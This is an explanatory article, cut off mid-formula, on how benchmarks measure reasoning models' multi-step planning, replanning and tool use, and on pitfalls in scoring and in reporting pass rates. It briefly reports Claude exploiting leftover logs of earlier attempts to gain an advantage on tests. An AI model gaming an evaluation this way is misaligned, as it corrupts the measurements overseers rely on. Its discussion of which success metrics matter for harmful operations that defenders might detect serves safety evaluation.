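# Measuring multi-step planning, plan adaptation and unfamiliar tool use in reasoning models

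## What these tests measure and how they are built

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Because the model only produces text, engineers run it in a loop so that it can carry out tasks. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A model run this way is called an agent. The surrounding software is called the harness, and it also supplies the model's prompt, tools, memory and limits. A tool is a function, program or web service, such as a calendar search or a payment form, that the agent can call to get information or change something.

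*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, points out that a score always reflects both the model and the harness. The same model may score differently in a different harness.

### The three abilities

Suppose an agent has to move a traveller's flight from Tuesday to Thursday, change her hotel to match, and notify the colleague meeting her at the airport. It needs a plan, meaning a set of actions, in a fixed order or with branches, that should lead from the present state to the goal. The order matters because if the agent cancels the hotel before it knows that Thursday's flight has a free seat, the traveller may end up with neither the hotel nor the new flight. The agent also has to wait until it knows the new arrival time before it messages the colleague.

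The booking service fails after the agent has moved the flight but before it has moved the hotel. The agent has to replan by finding out which changes took effect, keeping them, and looking for another way to do the rest. If it starts over, it could book a second flight.

Unfamiliar tool use means working out how a new tool works from its description and from what it returns when called. Here, the agent has to use a substitute hotel service whose interface it has never seen. The service takes a number of nights instead of the departure date the old one took, and it only holds the room until a further call confirms the booking.

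If an agent leaves a traveller without a room on Thursday, the failure alone does not show whether it lacked multi-step planning, plan adaptation or unfamiliar tool use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, criticise success rates in general for mixing the quality of the plan with the tool calls, the faults of the environment and the agent's recovery from them. One remedy is to change a single condition and run the same tasks again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this with timeouts and error responses, which are relevant to replanning, and separately with altered tool interfaces (renamed parameters, reordered fields), which are relevant to unfamiliar tool use. Each measure is the success rate under the changed condition divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from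 80% to 60% when tools fail therefore scores 0.75.

The ratio can be misleading unless the success rates are reported with it, because an agent that completes 10% of tasks both with and without faults gets a perfect 1. Renaming a tool's parameters doesn't change how the tool behaves, so the second measure covers only the milder kind of unfamiliarity.

Safety evaluators care about these abilities because some harmful operations take human experts days, during which they have to plan, recover from setbacks and use whatever systems they encounter. A model might pass a separate test of each skill and still fail to combine them, for instance by recovering from an error and then forgetting what it was trying to do. Evaluators therefore also test models on whole operations, some of them on cyber ranges (purpose-built simulated networks), and estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length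 of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

### The parts of an evaluation

No settled standard exists for building such tests. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a first draft of its guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes that evaluate AI, excluded agent tests from its own best-practice document because these tests raise additional questions about reliability, harness design and the set-up of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works.

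The tests nonetheless share much the same basic parts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a task by a description in words, a starting state, a set of tools and a check on the final state. Evaluators must also set a budget and a number of attempts. An example close to the traveller's case is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for which Li, Ko and colleagues built 507 business tasks, 104 of them in travel and hospitality.

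In the travel tasks, the agent works for a fictional hotel group under a 3,684-word operating policy. Each task takes 4 to 19 actions, with an average of 8.8. A second language model plays the customer. Its opening request is fixed and often incomplete, and it gives further facts only when the agent asks for them. The customer is always cooperative and never changes its goal, so the scores do not measure how well the agent handles, for example, a customer who misremembers the booking reference.

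A task's description has to state everything the scorer checks. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, which found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the scorer checked only one location. When the strongest models fail every attempt at a task, the cause is more often a flaw in the task than its difficulty.

**Starting state.** Each travel task starts with a database of 98 invented records in 17 tables. The evaluator restores it before every attempt because leftover data can give away the answer. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of code changes from earlier attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar leak in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors.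 Correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could reach them.

The travel agent has 28 tools for looking up information and 10 for changing records. The sandbox returns errors to the agent without repairing them. If a test depends on a live web service, an outage or rate limit can lower the score even though the agent is no worse. Zhu and colleagues advise evaluators to detect such interruptions and stop the run.

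**Budget.** The token budget is how much text a model may read and write during one attempt. Agents use it up quickly because the model rereads the accumulated history on every turn. In the travel tasks, Claude Opus 5 processed about 41,000 tokens per turn over about 12 turns, or roughly half a million tokens for one customer's request. Evaluators may also limit turns, running time or the length of each reply. Li and colleagues capped most models at 4,096 output tokens per call and set reasoning effort to medium, and they acknowledge that their results depend on such choices. Under limits like these, a model that would have succeeded with more tokens for reasoning is counted as failing.

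### The scorer

An agent may end with "your flight has been booked" without having booked anything. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which in this case is whether a reservation exists in the database. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in about 81% of them, the agent had finished cleanly and called at least one tool that changes records. A scorer that checked only for those two signs would have counted all of these failures as successes.

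In scoring by a program, code checks the result, for example that the new reservation exists, the old one is gone and nobody else's booking has changed. This is fast, cheap and repeatable, but the program checks only the conditions its designers thought of. The customer-service test *τ-bench* (2024) includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran a dummy agent that returned only empty responses on the test's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

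Comparison with a reference means checking a model's result against a stored answer, plan or end state. For written answers, requiring an exact match rejects correct replies that are worded differently, while searching the reply for the right phrase can accept a sentence that denies it or one that lists every possible answer. The effect on a score can be very large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…". After the evaluators corrected this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

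Comparing end states avoids the trouble with wording, and a program can do it, so the two methods often overlap. Li and colleagues check the final database against one stored correct version and let the agent reach it by any route, so they had to exclude tasks with more than one defensible outcome. Without that exclusion, a good solution can be marked wrong. Anthropic reports that this happened to Opus 4.5 when it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

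Some outputs, such as a written plan or the tone of a refusal, can't be scored against a stored answer. Evaluators instead have a language model judge them using set criteria and often a reference. Sun and colleagues score plans this way, with the rule that a departure from the reference is not in itself a logical error if the alternative would work. A model can assess meaning where a program cannot, but its errors affect the score, and they may be more common in one direction than the other. In a side study by Li and colleagues, two models judged whether the simulated customer's replies were supported by the facts of the task, and two people then checked 120 of the labels. Both people agreed with all 60 "supported" labels, but of the 60 "unsupported" labels, one person agreed with 32 and the other with 30.

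Anthropic advises grading with programs where possible and model judges where necessary, with people calibrating the judges. Li and colleagues' own tasks roughly follow this advice. A program alone grades 477 of them, and the other 30 also use a model to judge the agent's final message.

### Repeated attempts

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model samples each token from a range of likely ones. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report one or more of three figures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which comes from *τ-bench*, is the chance that all k succeed.

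If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.6 of completing a task on each of k = 5 independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − 0.4^5, about 99%, and pass^k is 0.6^5, about 8%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success over repeated tries and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

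Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate pass@k and pass^k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The unbiased estimates are 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Substituting c/n for p is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average. With 12 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, substitution gives a pass^k of 7.8%, while the unbiased estimate is 5.1%.

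Attempts are also not always independent. If the test machine runs short of memory, several may fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent, and the simple formulas no longer hold.

A commoner mistake is to put the average success rate of a whole benchmark into a formula that holds for one task. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model, with these results for five of the models:

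| Model (developer) | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

Claude Opus 5 passed nearly half the tasks all 20 times (241, in the last column), never passed 106, and had mixed results on the remaining 160. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass a given task all 20 times about 0.03% of the time, and there would be about an 87% chance that the last column showed zero. GPT-5.4 has almost the same average but had mixed results on 334 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues' complaint applies here, that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably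 on certain tasks from one that fails at random.

The most relevant figure for a harmful operation depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If someone can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, the relevant figure is pass@k. If the first failure would alert the defenders, pass@1 is the better guide. If the operation needs the same difficult step to work k times without failing, the relevant figure is pass^k.

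## Planning problems with answers a program can check

The travel tasks test planning together with conversation, company policy and record-keeping. To test planning alone, researchers use a much older kind of problem called classical planning. The rules are complete, every action does exactly what its description states, and no tool is unfamiliar, so a score on these problems measures only multi-step planning.

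### States, actions and goals

A classical planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For an action a, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, write pre(a) for the preconditions, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is applicable in a state s if s contains all of pre(a), and it then produces the new state

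s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state without the facts in del(a) and with those in add(a). In a valid plan, each action is applicable when its turn comes, and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and a task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal. Here is an action for putting a block on a table, where ?ob stands for any block:

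```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

A planner is a program that searches for a plan. Checking a plan, as a validator does, is much easier. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can read each action, that the action's preconditions hold in the current state, and that the goal holds at the end. A plan that fails any of these checks is invalid.

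The validator carries out each plan instead of comparing it with a reference plan, so a valid plan passes even if it differs from the reference. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. GPT-4's plan had six actions, two of them unnecessary, and the reference plan had four, but both are valid. Tests that require the shortest or otherwise optimal plan need a further check, which most of the results below do not include.

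### A worked example

Blocksworld is a standard test domain with a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. It can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top, and can stack a block only on a clear one.

Suppose that C is on A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

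| Step | Action | Why it is applicable | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and the hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B and C is clear | B on C; A on the table |
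| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and the hand is empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A and B is clear | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists. A and B both have to move because they end up on other blocks, C has to move because it is on top of A, and each move takes two actions.

Achieving the two parts of the goal one after the other takes ten actions, whichever part comes first. To get A on B first, the hand moves C to the table and stacks A on B, which takes four actions. It then has to take A off again, undoing the part already achieved, because it can't pick up B and put it on C while A is on top of B. If the hand instead starts by stacking B on C, C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of the tower when it should be at the top.

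Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. The first two steps of the correct plan achieve neither part of the goal and are needed only because step 5 requires A to be clear. A model that picks whichever action seems to bring it closest to the goal will go wrong at the start.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because earlier claims about models' planning rested on everyday tasks, for which a model might already know a suitable plan from its training text. They used two domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. These were Blocksworld and Logistics, which is about delivering packages. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of test. In two of them the model must produce a plan, and in the other six it does something simpler, such as judging whether a given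 plan works or adjusting a plan after an unexpected change.

PlanBench also includes obfuscated versions of both domains, which replace the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones but keep its logical structure. For example, "Pick up B" might become "q7f x2", with every precondition and effect renamed to match. Obfuscation makes no difference to a planner because it uses names only as labels.

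Obfuscating the tasks greatly lowered language models' scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the Blocksworld tasks. The same group's *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that such models solved only a few percent of the obfuscated version. The group concluded that the models were doing approximate retrieval, meaning that they reproduced something close to plans in their training data rather than working out new ones. A 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help other systems to do so.

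Another reason for doubt was that asking a model to criticise its own plan brought no improvement in experiments summarised by Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. Repeated prompting did help, but only because the model produced more candidates until an external checker accepted one, which improves pass@k rather than pass@1.

OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated versions. These tasks are small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also tested o1 on longer problems and on problems with no solution, and judged that its gains over earlier models were neither general nor robust.

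### Reasoning models against competition planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and a revised version includes the 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the exact problems in training. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks, and some Blocksworld plans exceed 1,000 steps.

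Each model got one attempt per task, in a single call without tools. The prompt contained the PDDL domain and task files, two examples with plans from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. A task counted as solved if VAL, a widely used validator, accepted the plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

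| System | Solved, standard names | Solved, obfuscated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

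Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Even so, the lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks. Treating the 360 tasks as a random sample gives each of the two totals a standard error of about 9, so the order at the top could easily change with another set of tasks. The results by domain, with standard names, are far less even than the totals:

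| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 |
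| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 30 |

Without Childsnack, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved fewer tasks than the planner, 201 against 211. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as it does in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, where the model must coordinate several vehicles with different jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as the planner.

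Gemini's reasoning text helps explain this. In Blocksworld, the model often moves every block to the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. In the worked example, this method gives the six-action plan and avoids both traps. It always works in Blocksworld and requires no search, although the plan may be longer than necessary. Someone who knows such a method can produce a valid plan of hundreds of steps, so a plan's length is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

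### What a drop under obfuscation shows

If a model used only the logical structure, new names would not change its score. Every model that solved any tasks solved fewer under obfuscation, so these models all use what the names mean. That doesn't mean they can't plan, because a person given "q7f x2" instead of "pick up B" would also make more mistakes. Meaningful names are easier to keep track of and suggest which actions are useful.

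Obfuscation can also make a model run out of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures. Tighter limits would presumably make this worse. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* allowed 2,048 output tokens per answer, on tasks that included an obfuscated Blocksworld.

A small drop also does not prove that a model has stopped relying on memory. In its reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it could still draw on what it had learned about them in training. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, so these four domains are better evidence of how it plans without that knowledge. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved in them from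 141 to 134, a loss of 5%, compared with a drop from 104 to 97, or 7%, in the domains it recognised. If the model had depended on recognising domains, its score should have fallen more in the ones it didn't recognise, but it fell slightly less.

Some of the differences between individual domains are probably due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with obfuscated names than with normal ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner.

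Changing the structure in which a problem appears, as well as its names, would disguise it more thoroughly. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) treats Blocksworld as a path-finding problem on a star-shaped graph, with the table at the centre and each stack of blocks as a branch. Evaluators testing unfamiliar tool use hide the meaning of tool names for much the same reason.

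### What remains in dispute

Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether language models can plan is nearly settled. But in *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe early methods that generated a plan in a single attempt as inherently unsound and incomplete. Language models don't guarantee that every plan they return is valid (soundness) or that they will find a plan whenever one exists (completeness).

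The two sides disagree largely about what should count as planning. Corrêa and colleagues count solved tasks and accept that the models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. Their validator compensates for the lack of soundness by discarding invalid plans, but it cannot find plans the models miss. When Gemini 3.1 Pro fails on a task, as it did 115 times, the failure does not show whether a plan exists. Classical planners are also still clearly better when the task requires the shortest plan, and they run on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

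For safety evaluators, the success rate matters more than the missing guarantees, because a harmful operation needs only one workable plan, even if the model isn't guaranteed to find one every time. The validator is a bigger difference, because outside a test nobody can run a plan through a perfect simulation and discard it without consequences if it fails.

### Testing the parts of planning

ACPBench Hard tests eight component skills of planning separately, so that evaluators can see which part of the reasoning goes wrong. An earlier version used yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Kokel and colleagues made the questions open-ended because a planner never gets a list of answers to choose from. They wrote ten questions for each skill in each of 13 domains, 1,040 in all. The table illustrates the skills with the Blocksworld problem above and gives scores for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning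 model, and two reasoning models from OpenAI.

| Skill | A correct answer in the worked example | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability: list every action possible now | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Progression: list all effects of an action | After "unstack C from A", the hand holds C, A is clear, and so on | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Reachability: name a fact that can never become true | A is on A | 32% | 66% | 68% |
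| Action reachability: name an action that can never become possible | Stack A on A | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Validation: find the first impossible step in a sequence | Step 1, if the sequence starts with "pick up A" | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Justification: remove needless steps from a plan | Drop an added "pick up B, put down B" | 54% | 46% | 5% |
| Landmarks: name a fact that every plan must make true | A is clear | 29% | 56% | 49% |
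| Next action: name a step that shortens the remaining plan | Unstack C from A | 55% | 80% | 78% |

Checking some of these answers requires a planner. To find out whether "A is clear" is a landmark, the checker alters the problem so that any action that makes A clear also makes the goal unreachable. If the planner proves that the altered problem has no solution, every plan for the original problem must make A clear.

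Some of the low scores reflect the scoring method more than planning ability. An applicability answer gets no credit if it leaves out one action. With partial credit, o1-preview would rise from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview failed a validation question, its answer was one step off in 86% of cases, so it may often have found the faulty step and miscounted. Kokel and colleagues also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which may be too little for a model that reasons at length. GPT OSS 120B scored 79% on predicting the effects of actions but 0% on listing the available actions, a gap that seems too large to reflect ability alone.

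The low scores on action reachability seem more justified. o1-preview answered 16 of 130 questions correctly. Nine of those answers were "None", for problems in which every action can eventually become possible. Four others relied only on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself.

Wording also affects the results. DeepSeek V3 averaged 39% on the eight skills when the questions described the problem in template English, 44% in PDDL and 47% in both. But in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2025) found that English descriptions written by a language model worked better than either PDDL or simple templates.

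### One planning ability or two

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,040 questions to test whether the uneven scores reflect one ability or several. The study covered models from three open-weight families (Qwen, Gemma and Granite), the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly and after written reasoning, and in most cases also in an agent harness where they could keep notes in files.

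The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If there is one ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If there are two abilities and a question needs both, the chance is

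p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

If the first factor is 90% and the second is 20%, the model answers correctly 18% of the time. Improving only the first factor cannot raise that above 20%.

This version fitted the data best after Huang and colleagues allowed for its extra complexity. It correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, a modest gain over the 84.7% for a version with a single ability. A version in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other predicted no more than 84.7%.

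Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning is judging what an action requires and what it changes, and it matters most for progression, validation and applicability. Structural enumeration is working out what can or must happen across all the states that a problem allows, and it matters most for landmarks and the two kinds of reachability. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration.

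To test this interpretation, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of what could be reached. Its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described or searched the problem incorrectly. The model was much better at using the list than at producing it. The evidence is weaker for the other two skills, since the complete list raised accuracy on action reachability only from 6.9% to 10.0% and slightly lowered it on landmarks, from 53.8% to 52.3%.

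Answer choices can make the weakness harder to see. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they correctly answered 63.0% of yes/no questions on action reachability but only 2.8% of the open-ended ones. Guessing would get about 50% of the yes/no questions right.

It isn't clear whether these findings hold for the strongest models, because Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary systems and acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. A model also may not need structural enumeration for every plan, since the Blocksworld recipe that Gemini uses works without surveying the possible states.

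An agent could also translate the problem into a formal description and have a solver find the plan. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) reports that models used this way handle far larger problems than models that plan directly. Some kept perfect accuracy on Blocksworld problems with up to 10^165 possible states. Katz and colleagues describe a wider move towards having models build solvers. Tests that forbid tools, like Corrêa and colleagues', may therefore underestimate what an agent with access to a planner could do, at least where someone can state the rules of the problem completely.

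### Planning one action at a time

Corrêa and colleagues tested holistic planning, in which the model writes the complete plan before any action takes place. In step-wise planning, the model acts as an agent and chooses only the next action. Göbel and colleagues compared the two using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition.

In holistic planning, the model wrote a plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again without feedback on what was wrong. In step-wise planning, the model worked in a simulator that could list the applicable actions, carry out one action, report the new state and return to the start. Both methods and the planner Fast Downward had 180 seconds per task.

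Fast Downward solved 87 tasks, step-wise planning 68 and holistic planning 65. With one run per task, the three-task difference between step-wise and holistic planning could easily be chance. Their token use differed much more. Step-wise planning used about 255,000 tokens per solved task, and holistic planning used about 45,000. The step-wise agent stopped early on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable, but holistic planning solved four of them.

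The small gain is surprising, because the simulator listed the possible actions and worked out their effects for the model. Göbel and colleagues think the model lacked a signal of progress. The simulator confirms that an action is legal but doesn't indicate whether it brings the goal closer, so the model has to judge that. In the worked example, picking up B first is legal but doesn't help reach the goal. A coding agent gets better information from its environment, because a failing test shows that something is wrong and often where.

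The 180-second time limit may also have held step-wise planning back. On one of the hardest tasks, which neither Fast Downward nor holistic planning solved, the step-wise agent found a plan of 186 actions in roughly two minutes. At that pace, it could not have finished a plan of much more than 300 actions in time, even without mistakes. Göbel and colleagues propose including an estimate of the distance to the goal in each simulator reply, which would test their explanation directly.

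## Why success falls as the number of steps grows

A plan of 300 actions is invalid if even one of them is wrong. An agent working on a long task can also fail because of one mistake, although it can sometimes notice and correct it. A simple formula predicts how quickly success should fall as tasks get longer. Test results that differ from this prediction give clues to why models fail.

### The compounding formula

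Suppose that a task has n steps, that all of them must go right, and that the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others. The chance of getting all n right then has the same form as pass^k, with steps in place of attempts:

P(success) = p^n.

With 95% reliability per step, an agent completes a 32-step task about 19% of the time.

Now suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. A step then ends well if the agent gets it right at once, with probability p, or gets it wrong and repairs it, with probability (1 − p)r. This gives

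P(success) = [p + (1 − p)r]^n.

If r is 0.5, the model repairs half its errors, which has the same effect as making half as many. Reliability per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and success on the 32-step task rises from 19% to about 44%.

| Reliability per step | Success over 32 steps | Success over 32 steps, half of errors repaired | Steps at which success drops below 50%, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
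| 90% | 3% | 19% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 14 |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98% | 693 |

The last column solves p^n = s for n, giving n = ln(s)/ln(p), with s = 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a one-step test, but makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. The formula also works with working time in place of steps if the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute.

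### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that errors are independent. As with pass^k, it gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over tasks that differ in reliability. An agent with 99% reliability per step on half of a benchmark's tasks and 91% on the other half averages 95%, but it completes 39% of the tasks over 32 steps, twice what the formula predicts from that average.

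Errors with a common cause have a similar effect. If an agent misreads the date a traveller asked for, it may get ten steps wrong, but it still fails only one task.

Other departures lower the success rate. One error may make the next more likely, and repairs use up tokens the agent needs for the rest of the task. The share r also varies by type of error. An agent can often undo a change to a hotel booking, but it can't unsend a message to the traveller's colleague. Evaluators can estimate r by making tools fail on purpose.

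### Carrying out a known plan

An agent can fail a long task because it never finds a workable plan or because it makes a mistake while carrying one out. Gemini, for example, used a fixed method for Blocksworld that left little to plan, so most of the work was keeping track of the blocks.

Sinha and colleagues built a test that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total after those two turns is 7. The model receives the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary, so the test measures only execution.

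All but the smallest Qwen and Gemma models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, its average reliability was below about 95.5% per step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so the length of the history was not a problem for them. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse they did, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models are trained to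 continue their context in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first error, because the history contains no errors until then. After that error, it makes the model less reliable on later steps, so it is harder to recover.

Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The model also no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns, so it approaches each turn afresh. Deleting the history helped models that didn't use written reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

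Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below applies the compounding formula to their results:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied reliabilities differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Both models date from 2025. The task is easier than most long work because a model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

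### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The distinction between planning and execution is central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). Its best-known test is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked by size on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the stack is on another peg.

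To move the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, and afterwards move them back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

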